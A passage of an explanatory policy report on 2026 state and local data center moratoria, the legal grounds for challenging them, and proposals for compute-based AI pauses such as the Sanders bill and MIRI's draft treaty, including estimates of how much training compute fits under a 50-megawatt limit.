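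Their effect on AI is correspondingly small. Foley & Lardner count more than 130 data centers operating in New York, while the headline on Izaguirre's report describes the state as having almost none. Both can be right if most of the 130 are small. Owners can keep running these data centers and can fill them with newer chips as long as they need no new discretionary permit. A modest AI project, such as the 14 megawatts that Vulcan is considering at its old crypto mine, would fall below every threshold in the table.

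### Time to write rules, or time lost?

The best argument for New York's pause is that it gives the state time to decide who pays for the grid. If a utility builds lines and substations for a data center that then shrinks or never opens, its other customers may have to cover the cost. During the freeze, DPS is considering a fund that data centers would pay into up front, partly as insurance against that outcome. The state's economic development agency is also drafting terms for towns to use in bargaining with developers, and its outline includes a suggested contribution of $1 million per megawatt, according to Greenberg Traurig. At that rate, the smallest data center the order covers would contribute $50 million. The rate is roughly an eighth of what Digihost expected to spend per megawatt to convert its Alabama mine for AI.

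Without a freeze, developers would have an incentive to get permits before any of this took effect, and they can probably move quickly, since 8 gigawatts joined the queue in 2025. The freeze also gives the state some bargaining power, because companies that want to build have a reason to help DPS finish.

The Business Council of New York State objected mostly to the Act's permanent rules, which it called "expansive and unworkable mandates", News From The States reported. Ed Nadeau, who heads the state's pipe trades association, told the same reporters that his only concern with the bill was the construction jobs his members would lose during the 12-month freeze. Hochul's order kept the freeze and left out the mandates. That may be why critics complained that it would kill jobs and drive investment out of the state, as WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*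 (2026) reported, but did not raise the longer list of objections made to the Act.

Lost investment is a cost, but it's hard to say how large. Some of the 12 gigawatts in the queue would never have been built, because developers commonly ask for power in several places and build in one. A one-year delay may send an AI training center to another state, but probably not a data center that has to be near New York's banks and exchanges.

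The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, also objects that a pause is no substitute for oversight. New York's mining law supports that view, because it held up permits for two years and produced no rules for the mines. A pause on new data centers also does nothing about the noise, water use or power costs of existing ones. Supporters of the order can answer that, unlike the mining law, it set several agencies to work on rules at once, with dates for most of them. But those agencies are mostly preparing guidance or recommendations. Binding rates would still have to come from the Public Service Commission, and Hochul plans to ask the legislature for changes to tax incentives and cost sharing in its 2027 session, which runs from January to June.

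States can also regulate data centers without a freeze. A proposed North Carolina bill would end tax incentives for data centers, charge them special electricity rates and require them to keep enough clean generation on site to offset at least a quarter of their peak demand. Developers could keep building while legislators debated the bill, and some would probably finish before the rules applied.

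## On what grounds can a data center moratorium be challenged?

In 2026, developers sued at least six local governments over data center freezes or bans, but nobody appears to have sued over New York's order or Oregon's pause. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had also imposed a moratorium on data center approvals by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. It was unclear then whether anyone would sue the state. No appeals court seems to have ruled on any of these measures.

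Three of the local suits had no known outcome by early December. In Gibraltar, Michigan, two companies claim that a moratorium unlawfully stopped their application, as Petrus reports in *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project* (2026). In DeKalb County, Georgia, a landowner is seeking $30 million, claiming that the county misled it for years about whether it could build, according to WSB-TV's *$30M lawsuit claims DeKalb leaders approved building data center, then issued moratorium* (2026). In Hawkins County, Tennessee, a crypto company claims that the county's ban is unconstitutional, arbitrary and contrary to state law. Electric 94.9's *Hawkins County leaders address ongoing data mining center lawsuit* (2026) covers the status of that case in June.

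Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium after one of the other three suits. In another, a North Carolina judge sided with a developer against Chatham County, and in the third, a federal judge largely dismissed the case against Nashville.

The closest thing to a challenge in New York is TeraWulf's lawsuit against the town of Lansing. TeraWulf, a Bitcoin miner that also builds data centers, sued in November as the town prepared zoning changes that would prohibit its project. According to *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026), the suit concerned public records and open meetings. It did not address the merits of a ban.

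### Does this government have the power?

The simplest argument, that the county had no authority to impose the moratorium, has worked best so far. A county has only the powers its state gives it, so a developer can ask a judge to void the moratorium without deciding whether it violates the Constitution.

Hill County's commissioners adopted a one-year moratorium by three votes to two on May 12, 2026. RCM Hill, which wanted to build a 1,235-megawatt data center there, sued on May 27. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) quotes the county's top official as telling a public hearing "it's illegal" before he voted for the moratorium. The county attorney told commissioners that he didn't believe they had the authority to impose it and that no redrafting would help. The commissioners repealed the moratorium eight days after RCM Hill sued and replaced it with a checklist for developers.

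The repeal was only a partial win for developers, because the checklist still requires them to submit detailed information on traffic, infrastructure and the resources a project would use. K&L Gates warns in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) that a county can use such requirements to influence a project's timing and cost without formally blocking it, though the firm questions whether the county has even that power. Elsewhere in Texas, a Hood County judge dismissed a suit by developers who wanted automatic approval for two projects, and the county continued reviewing them (Rivas Valenzuela, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*, 2026). Counties may therefore be safer in court if they review projects slowly than if they openly freeze them.

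Some governments drop proposed moratoria before anyone sues. Forsyth County, North Carolina, did so after its attorney warned of legal challenges, as Laissle reports in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (2026).

A state legislature doesn't have this problem, because it has the general police power that counties lack. A governor acting alone might.

### A governor without the legislature

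New York's leading case on the limits of executive rulemaking is about cigarettes. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on smoking in public places. The council had a broad mandate to protect public health, but the court found that it had crossed from applying policy into making it. Four things led the court to that view:

- The council had weighed health against economic interests and written in exemptions, such as one for bars, that had nothing to do with health.
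- It had written a whole code from scratch instead of filling in the details of a statute.
- Legislators had tried repeatedly to pass smoking limits and had failed to agree.
- The rules required no special expertise in public health.

Judges weigh these four considerations, so a challenger need not win on all of them. The case concerned an agency, but the same court had already limited governors' power in *Rapp v. Carey* (1978). It voided an executive order that required state employees to disclose their finances, because the governor had gone beyond what the legislature had authorized.

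Kathy Hochul's order is vulnerable on the first point because its exemptions for medical care, education and manufacturing reflect a judgment about which uses are worth the power. A hospital's servers need as much cooling as anyone else's. The state has a better answer on the second point, since the order created no new standards for data centers. It told DEC to wait for a study under an environmental review law that the legislature had passed.

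The third point is the most interesting because New York's legislators did agree. They passed their own moratorium, and the governor issued hers while their bill was still unsigned. Cuddy & Feder, a New York law firm that prefers her version, writes that the order "obviates the need" to sign the bill. A developer could quote that to argue that she substituted her policy for the legislature's. The state would reply that legislators who voted for a stricter freeze can hardly have objected to a milder one.

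The order will probably become harder to defend the longer it lasts. A short delay to study an unfamiliar kind of project looks like ordinary administration, but a three-year delay would look more like a ban that no legislature had enacted. Cuddy & Feder also point out that generic environmental reviews can run long.

Timing may explain why nobody has sued. New York usually allows four months to bring the special court proceeding used to challenge a state agency's action. That period ended in mid-November for the order itself, although a developer whose application DEC shelves later could probably still bring a case. Developers also have reason not to antagonize the officials writing the rules they will have to follow.

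### When does a pause take property?

The Fifth Amendment requires a government to pay for private property it takes. A rule that eliminates all the economic value of land generally counts as a taking. Judges assess less severe rules under the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), weighing the economic impact, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action.

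In *Tahoe-Sierra*, landowners argued that a total building freeze had destroyed all the value of their land for 32 months, so the government automatically owed them compensation. The majority refused to treat those months as a separate piece of property. Land that nobody can build on this year still has value if building may resume later, so courts must apply the *Penn Central* balancing test to a temporary freeze. The owners had not asked the Court to apply that test to their individual lots, so an owner with an unusually severe loss may still have a claim under it.

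RCM Hill tried to show such a loss. It had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million, or roughly $100,000 an acre, while the county appraised most of the land at $7,100 an acre as farmland. The company argued that its right to buy the land had negative value without a data center.

RCM Hill would have struggled to prove an automatic taking, since farmland worth $7,100 an acre has not lost all its value. It had a better argument about expectations, because the county's top official had signed a letter confirming that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit. The company had spent nearly $1 million in reliance on such assurances. But it did not yet own the land, and Texas Tribune (2026) reports that it wanted $100 million in damages, more than a hundred times what it had spent.

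The case also showed how a short freeze can cause a long delay. To keep its place in a one-time study by the Texas grid operator, RCM Hill had to attest by July 10 that it held every discretionary local approval or needed none. The moratorium prevented it from attesting to either. According to the complaint, losing that place would have set the project back by a year or more under the operator's schedule. A judge applying *Penn Central* would have to decide whether to count only the months of the freeze or also the lost place in the queue. *Tahoe-Sierra* does not settle this, because it concerned house lots by a lake, whose owners had no place in a queue to lose.

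Owners can also claim a vested right, which protects a project that has gone far enough under the old rules. States differ on how far is enough. North Carolina's statutes are generous, and Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) relied on them to challenge Chatham County's one-year moratorium. The company had spent over $11 million on a 750-megawatt project, and in October 2025 the county planning department confirmed in writing that zoning allowed a data center there "by right", meaning without further discretionary approval. The company argued that this letter was a development permit and exempted the project. A state judge ruled for the company, and the headline of Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban* suggests that the relief was an exemption for this project.

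A developer would find it harder to claim vested rights in New York, where courts generally require an owner to hold a valid permit and to have made substantial changes and spent substantial money under it. A company whose application DEC has put on hold has no such permit.

In Nashville, where the property claim was unclear, DC BLOX challenged a moratorium under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The company had bought land beside the city's zoo, and the zoning administrator had ruled that a data center was an acceptable use there, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). After months of protest, the council voted unanimously on July 21 to pause data center permits until December 1. DC BLOX called this a "targeted attack", Nashville Scene reports.

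That guarantee gives a business little protection. A law that does not burden a fundamental right or single out a group such as a race needs only a rational basis, and the judge can accept any plausible one, even if the council never mentioned it. A company that claims officials singled it out must show that they treated similar businesses better for no rational reason, which is difficult when the pause covers every data center in the city. A federal court largely dismissed the suit on October 7, according to Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, which appears to cover the same ruling, reports that the judge found the company inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was asserting. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company can try again.

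Developers in Tennessee and Michigan can at least get into court early. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for both states, held in another Nashville case that an owner's takings and due process claims were ripe because the city would not process its building permit application in the normal way. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* of the case doesn't mention a data center, but the same reasoning could help a developer whose application a city has frozen. New York's order has a similar effect on applications, but New York is in a different circuit, where the ruling isn't binding.

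Takings claims also offer a limited remedy, since an owner who wins gets money but the freeze can stay. Counties fear these claims because a single award could exceed their annual budget. States have less to fear in federal court, where sovereign immunity usually blocks suits for damages, but owners can still seek compensation in state court.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state commerce. A freeze that barred out-of-state companies but let local ones build would almost certainly fail in court. New York's order applies to both. Challengers might call its exemption for the Empire AI university consortium favoritism, but courts have tended to let states favor their own public institutions over private businesses, local or not.

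Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses equally stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the label could say where they came from. The grower would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant, and the Court found that burden too great for so small a benefit.

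*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very tight pens, although nearly all of its pork came from other states. Producers argued that a state may not pass laws that in practice control how businesses operate elsewhere. The justices rejected any such general rule, and a five-justice majority upheld the dismissal of the suit.

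The justices disagreed about whether courts can balance a law's costs against its benefits. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues thought judges have no way to weigh costs in dollars against a moral benefit such as the humane treatment of animals. Four justices would have let the pork producers try to prove an excessive burden. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the four, counted six members of the Court who still accepted the *Pike* test, so a developer can still use it.

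A data center freeze should survive a commerce clause challenge more easily than the pork law did. It regulates buildings inside the state, and its benefits, such as lower bills and quieter neighborhoods, go to people who live there. A freeze does force some computing to come from elsewhere, but the commerce clause protects the interstate market, not a company's preferred location, and data centers in other states can serve customers within a fraction of a second. The ease of relocating therefore helps a state defend a freeze in court, even though it undermines a freeze meant to slow AI.

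### What Washington has done about state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a budget bill provision meant to keep states from enforcing their AI laws for years. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state ones.

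The order excluded data centers from one part of this plan, the proposed law, which was not to preempt state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from generally applicable permitting reforms. The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress would similarly stop states from regulating AI development but leave them their zoning power over where AI infrastructure goes.

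The carve-out gives states some reassurance but no legal right. It limits what the president asked his advisers to propose and appears in the section on legislation, so it does not clearly restrain the task force. But an executive order can't preempt a state law by itself, so the task force would need to rely on a statute or the Constitution. Suing over a building permit would also be hard to reconcile with the president's promise to leave siting to the states.

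Older federal laws may cause New York more trouble than AI policy. A developer that fills federally protected wetlands needs a federal permit, and under the Clean Water Act the state has to certify the project's effect on water quality. If the state does not act within a reasonable period, which cannot exceed a year, it waives that authority. New York lost a 2018 pipeline case over this deadline, when the Second Circuit ruled that the year starts when DEC receives the request, not when DEC decides that the paperwork is complete. DEC would therefore risk a waiver if it held a request until the study was done, though it could still deny the request in time. Congress also gave states a year to rule on complete air permit applications for the largest new sources of pollution, and that limit might apply to a data center with a few hundred diesel generators.

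### Who can refuse a connection?

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to assert authority over connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission system. In its June 2026 orders, FERC claimed authority over the terms of transmission service but left siting and construction to the states.

That division protects a freeze like New York's. A company could have a right to transmission service on federal terms and still lack a state permit for its building, much as a utility in the 1983 nuclear case could hold a federal reactor license but no state certificate. A state would have a weaker case if it ordered a grid operator to refuse data centers or charge them a special transmission rate. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland program that effectively changed the price FERC had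 approved for a power plant's sales, even though states have the authority to encourage new plants.

In December 2022, the cabinet of the Canadian province of British Columbia ordered the utility regulator to release BC Hydro, the publicly owned power company, from its duty to connect new crypto mines for 18 months. The pause held up 21 projects that had asked for about 1,400 megawatts in total. Conifex Timber, a forestry company that planned to move into crypto mining, challenged the order in court. Utilities in the province must serve customers who ask and may not discriminate unduly among them, and Conifex argued that the cabinet had no power to set those duties aside for a single kind of customer.

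The province's Supreme Court, which is its trial court, dismissed the case in February 2024, and its Court of Appeal upheld the result in 2025. The judges considered whether the cabinet had reasonably used its statutory power to direct the regulator, not whether the pause was wise. They accepted that keeping electricity available and affordable for other customers was a legitimate reason to treat miners differently. A temporary pause may not stay temporary. In October 2025 the province announced that it would permanently ban new connections for crypto mining and make AI projects and other data centers compete for a limited amount of power.

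Conifex had fewer arguments than an American company would, because Canada's constitution doesn't guarantee property rights and Canadian courts have no close equivalent of the *Pike* test. American miners still lost a similar case, in which they sued a public utility in Grant County, Washington, on constitutional and other grounds for putting them in a separate class with higher rates. Federal courts ruled for the utility in 2020 and again on appeal in 2021. A utility has a good reason to treat one kind of customer differently if it can show that those customers bring unusual costs or risks.

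### What if the stated reason is AI itself?

Every state freeze so far rests on electricity, water and other local effects. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a national freeze, gives broader reasons. *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) quotes an interview in which he listed the economy, privacy, children's mental health and "existential threats as well". If a state legislature adopted his reasons, the legal analysis would change in several ways.

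The state would have some good arguments. Protecting people from danger is the core of the police power, and the rational basis test doesn't require legislators to prove that a danger is real. The 1983 ruling would not directly block a moratorium based on AI safety. The Court upheld California's nuclear moratorium on economic grounds and said a safety motive would have invalidated it, because Congress had reserved radiation safety for the federal government. Congress has passed no comparable law for the safety of AI models. The pork case also helps the state, since it let Californians act on a moral objection to farming practices in other states.

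Developers would first argue that the freeze does not achieve the state's goal. A pause on building in New York keeps noise out of New York, but New Yorkers would face almost the same danger from a model trained in Texas. Under *Pike*, courts would then weigh a smaller local benefit against the same burden on interstate commerce. Developers could also argue that a state interferes in foreign affairs when it tries to slow a technology that matters to national defense. Courts have sometimes struck down state laws on that ground even without a conflicting federal statute, but this argument is less certain because those cases mostly involved states passing judgment on foreign governments.

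A speech claim would also become more plausible if legislators said they wanted fewer AI models because of what the models tell people. A developer could then argue that the state was restricting expression by limiting the machines that produce it. A freeze based on the risk that models will help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems would be easier to defend. A freeze over water use resembles *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore that was being used for prostitution because the state was targeting the prostitution and not the books.

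An executive order would probably not survive a challenge if its purpose were to prevent harm from AI models rather than harm to the environment. DEC's authority to weigh a permit comes from environmental statutes, and neither DEC nor the Department of Public Service has expertise in whether a model is dangerous. Under *Boreali*, a governor's use of wetlands and air permits to slow AI would look very much like making new policy. A statute would avoid that objection, so a state that wanted to act for this reason would need to do so through its legislature.

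Legislators might try to give both kinds of reason. Under current law this would carry little legal risk, because a court needs only one adequate purpose to uphold an ordinary economic regulation. But if Congress adopted the division that the White House proposed, which would leave siting to the states but bar them from regulating AI development, judges would have to decide whether a data center moratorium regulated siting or AI development. Purpose would then matter as it did for reactors, and developers would search recordings of legislative hearings for evidence of it.

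## What would a compute-based pause need that these laws lacked?

The state and local freezes of 2026 limit data center construction, and most of their sponsors wanted to protect electricity bills, water and neighborhoods. A pause on AI itself would have to limit how much compute developers can use, wherever they use it, and someone would have to be able to check that they comply. Advocates have put forward a bill in Congress, a draft treaty and a one-sentence public statement.

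### A national freeze on building

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his data center moratorium in March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The AP judged the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

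The bill limits construction and upgrades. Its U.S. Senate text covers sites of any size that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts if they can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or use liquid to cool individual components. These features are typical of buildings for AI chips, so a developer could not avoid the limits by calling such a site an ordinary data center. But existing sites could keep training models around the clock with the chips they have.

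The Secretary of Energy would check compliance and could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and withhold later permits from owners who broke the rules. The secretary would also publish a quarterly report on every AI data center, covering its finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies. The report would not have to include how many chips a site has or what its owner trains on them, so officials would have to ask for that information.

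Only Congress could end the freeze. It would have to pass laws that meet all the bill's requirements, including that affected communities can reject a data center, and one of those laws would have to expressly end the moratorium.

The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in 2026 that they would support slowing AI if other countries did too. But the freeze would begin immediately, whether or not any other country joined. The bill's only pressure on other countries is its ban on exporting AI computing hardware to those without comparable laws.

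### A cap on training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and calls for stopping development well before that point.

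The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations, so developers could not avoid the cap by starting from an older, larger model.

The limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap, and people could keep using those models.

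To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Countries could also demand surprise inspections of suspicious sites, with a limit of 20 a year in any one country. They would have to protect whistleblowers. If a country kept breaking the rules, the others could use sanctions, then sabotage, and military strikes as a last resort.

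The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, such as a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, agreement that the field's methods would work on a superintelligence, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. They concede there is no political will for any of this yet.

### A statement without a mechanism

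In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it.

The statement doesn't specify an amount of compute, an inspector or who would decide whether the two conditions have been met. This lack of detail probably helped it attract signatures, since people who disagree about treaties can still support it. The Sanders bill quotes the statement, and Scher and colleagues say their draft describes what such a prohibition could look like in practice.

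### How much AI fits in 50 megawatts?

New York's order freezes data centers of 50 megawatts or more. A developer who built just below that limit and filled the site with H100s could power about 35,700 of them, since each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the equipment around it.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of a large training run waiting for data. If they average 35% of full speed, the site's chips would together perform about 1.25 × 10^19 operations a second, or 1.1 × 10^24 a day. The site would exceed MIRI's limit for an entire training run on its first day. In about three months it would reach 10^26, a hundred times the limit.

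The H100 is no longer a current chip, and by January 2026 it brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Analysts measure newer chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates both the power and the H100-equivalents of the largest sites, so it is easy to redo the calculation for 50 megawatts of the equipment at those sites.

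| Equipment | H100-equivalents in 50 megawatts | Days for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 35,700 | 93 |
| As at New Carlisle (Amazon) | 39,400 | 84 |
| As at Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 59,200 | 56 |
| As at Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 61,800 | 53 |

With the best of these chips, a 50-megawatt site can do as much computation as about 87 megawatts of H100s. The figures are rough because Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

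Other assumptions matter just as much. Scher and colleagues assume that developers train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and run the chips at 50% of their maximum speed. Under these assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic, the H100s would finish in about 33 days. If officials counted cooling toward the 50 megawatts, only 36 to 42 megawatts would be left for computers, and every training time in the table would be 20 to 40% longer.

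A developer could also split a run across sites. New York's order treats neighboring sites as one, but a company could put four 49-megawatt sites in four different counties. With chips like Abilene's, the four sites could together perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks at perfect efficiency. Exchanging results over long-distance connections would slow them down, but even at half that efficiency, the run would take about four weeks.

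A cap on the total operations in a training run closes this gap, because it counts operations wherever they happen. MIRI's draft also counts separate machines as one cluster if their owners network them to work together. Enforcing that rule still depends on detecting these networks, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a treaty might have to prohibit research on decentralized training, which makes it easier to split a run across separate machines.

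Lowering the megawatt limit would not help much, because a limit as strict as MIRI's limit on chips would also cover supermarkets and office buildings. MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s corresponds to about 22 kilowatts, less than a two-thousandth of New York's limit. Electricity is a convenient measure for a utility commission, but a pause on AI needs somebody to count the chips and check what they are being used for.

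### Where the large sites are

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Texas has 15 of them, Ohio and Virginia seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa four each. Epoch AI names these as the leading states and gives no figures for New York or Oregon, so each probably has four or fewer.

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1,246 megawatts and has overtaken New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest site. The next three are in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The top five together have 28% of the power that Epoch AI counts. The five sites that will be largest once their owners finish building are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee.

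New York's pause therefore affects none of the leading sites, and neither does Oregon's. Governor Tina Kotek first halted data center construction on state land, then told regulators in October to pause environmental permits, as OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reports.

Governor Greg Abbott's moratorium on data center approvals in Texas matters more. A long moratorium could affect AI companies' plans, since no state has more of the sites on Epoch AI's list. But it does not shut down data centers that are already running, such as the 824-megawatt Stargate Abilene.

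Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its list of sites covered 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. Most of the listed sites are American. Companies could train large models at these sites, but they use much of the equipment to serve customers.

### Limits that wear out

Most of the state freezes let existing data centers install better chips. If Amazon replaced the chips at New Carlisle with ones as efficient as Abilene's, the site's compute would rise 57%, from 818,000 to about 1.28 million H100-equivalents, without using more power. The new chips might need different racks and cooling, but the site would already have the building and power supply. The Sanders bill would prevent such upgrades, but New York's order generally would not.

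A cap on training runs has a different weakness. Developers keep finding algorithms that get the same results from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that continued, in four years and two months a run at the limit of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as a run of 10^26 does today. Progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required operations by a factor of about seven.

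The limit on chips would become less effective in the same way. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower it from 16 H100s to about five after a year and to one after two and a half years. Eventually, ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be a concern, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible.

MIRI's figures are already out of date. By the same estimate, a training run of 10^24 operations today should produce a better model than DeepSeek-V3, which MIRI's proposed limit was meant to rule out. MIRI expected something like this and warned that its plan might stop working if governments waited.

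Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the compute cap to compensate for better algorithms. The MIRI draft also lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. Its monitoring of training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would help officials notice when small models were becoming more capable.

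The draft also restricts research. Developers whose runs needed approval could use only methods on an approved list, and governments would ban work that brings superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues dislike this but see no alternative, because progress would otherwise continue through better algorithms. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

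A ban on algorithmic research is probably the hardest part of the plan to accept. A government can enforce a compute cap by counting chips, but to police research it has to interview scientists about their ideas. In the United States, the ban would also invite free speech claims, which a freeze on construction mostly avoids. A pause without the ban might still be useful for a few years, particularly if the compute cap made it harder to test new algorithms at scale.

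### Who decides that AI is safe enough?

California's nuclear law may be hard to satisfy, but it specifies who decides and on what basis. The Energy Commission must find that there is a "demonstrated technology" for disposing of the waste. The superintelligence statement requires a consensus without specifying which scientists count, how many must agree or who would ask them.

People could disagree about what counts as a broad consensus that AI is safe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task. If a later survey put that share at 15%, some people would see such a consensus, while others would still find the risk unacceptable.

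Public support is easier to measure, since a country can hold a vote, as Oregon and Massachusetts must before anyone builds a reactor.

The MIRI draft names an executive council as the decision-maker. The council would begin with only the United States and China and act by consensus, so either country could keep the restrictions in place by itself. In California, by contrast, a finding in favor of reactors stands unless legislators act against it. A country could leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

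It is unclear whether anyone could meet the condition, because a full test would require building the systems that the pause is meant to prevent. Researchers can show that their methods work on today's models, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Californians had a similar argument in 1977 over whether engineers had "demonstrated" nuclear waste disposal, which also could not be fully tested in advance.

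Drafters therefore have to choose between two kinds of condition for ending a pause. Inspectors could check a research field's record on existing models, but that record might not carry over to a superintelligence. Proof that a superintelligence would be safe is a better guarantee, but nobody knows what such a proof would contain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that, ideally, international approval of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) might determine what developers can do, but it uses compute thresholds because the science of AI safety is not ready. A compute-based pause would thus restrict compute, which officials can count, until they were satisfied about safety, which they can't yet measure.

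If the condition for ending the pause were never met, some supporters would still consider the pause a success, because they think nobody should build a superintelligence without showing that it would spare humanity. People who think the danger is much lower would see a permanent ban that held back medicine and science. The MIRI draft would reduce that harm by allowing the use of existing models and letting officials exempt work on self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing.

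States may also relax a condition that cannot be met. Kentucky and New Jersey gave up waiting for a permanent waste site and accepted storage instead. Governments under pressure from AI companies and their customers could likewise weaken the condition for ending a pause, for example by treating several years without a disaster as proof of safety. A fixed end date has failed too, since New York's mining freeze expired before its study was written.

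The draft treaty calls for a review conference every three years, but does not require anyone to report at these conferences whether the conditions for lifting the pause have been met. Such a duty would be easy to add, and it would keep officials from forgetting about the pause, as California's commission has more or less done. The restrictions could stay in force if a report was late, so that a delay would not end the pause by accident.

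### Chips are easier to control than land

Past relocations suggest that no single state can slow AI, but a national or international rule would not necessarily fail. When Singapore paused data centers, Johor could offer land, electricity and water to the companies that left. But neither Johor nor any American state can offer AI chips without a supplier. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, and few companies can make the equipment its factories need.

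In Aguirre's plan, the countries that manufacture advanced chips would negotiate limits among themselves, then withhold high-end hardware from countries that refused to join. The chips would report how much computing they had done to their owner and to an international agency. Bitcoin miners could escape China's ban because other countries were free to buy and run mining machines. Under a rule like Aguirre's, an owner who moved chips to another member country would face the same limits there.

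Large AI sites are also hard to hide. A data center with 100,000 H100s is conspicuous because of its size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Civilians can already do much of this. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how Epoch AI finds sites using satellite images, public permits and other open sources.

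Inspectors cannot tell just by locating a data center whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. At first, they would need regular physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues expect that secure remote monitoring mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, plus a year or two to fit to existing chips.

A national freeze would solve less of the problem than an international one. It would stop companies from moving between American states, and the export ban in the Sanders bill would make it harder to move abroad. How much harder would depend largely on how far American law applied to chips that a Taiwanese factory ships directly to a third country. In any case, Chinese developers would continue. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement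 between the two countries might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

Those estimates make cooperation with China the most important requirement, and probably the most difficult. The MIRI draft would have American and Chinese officials open their data centers to each other's inspectors. It cites arms control treaties under which the Soviet Union and the United States inspected each other's missile sites. But those governments were limiting weapons that both already had, and neither expected to earn a large part of its income from them.

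### Nineteen days in June

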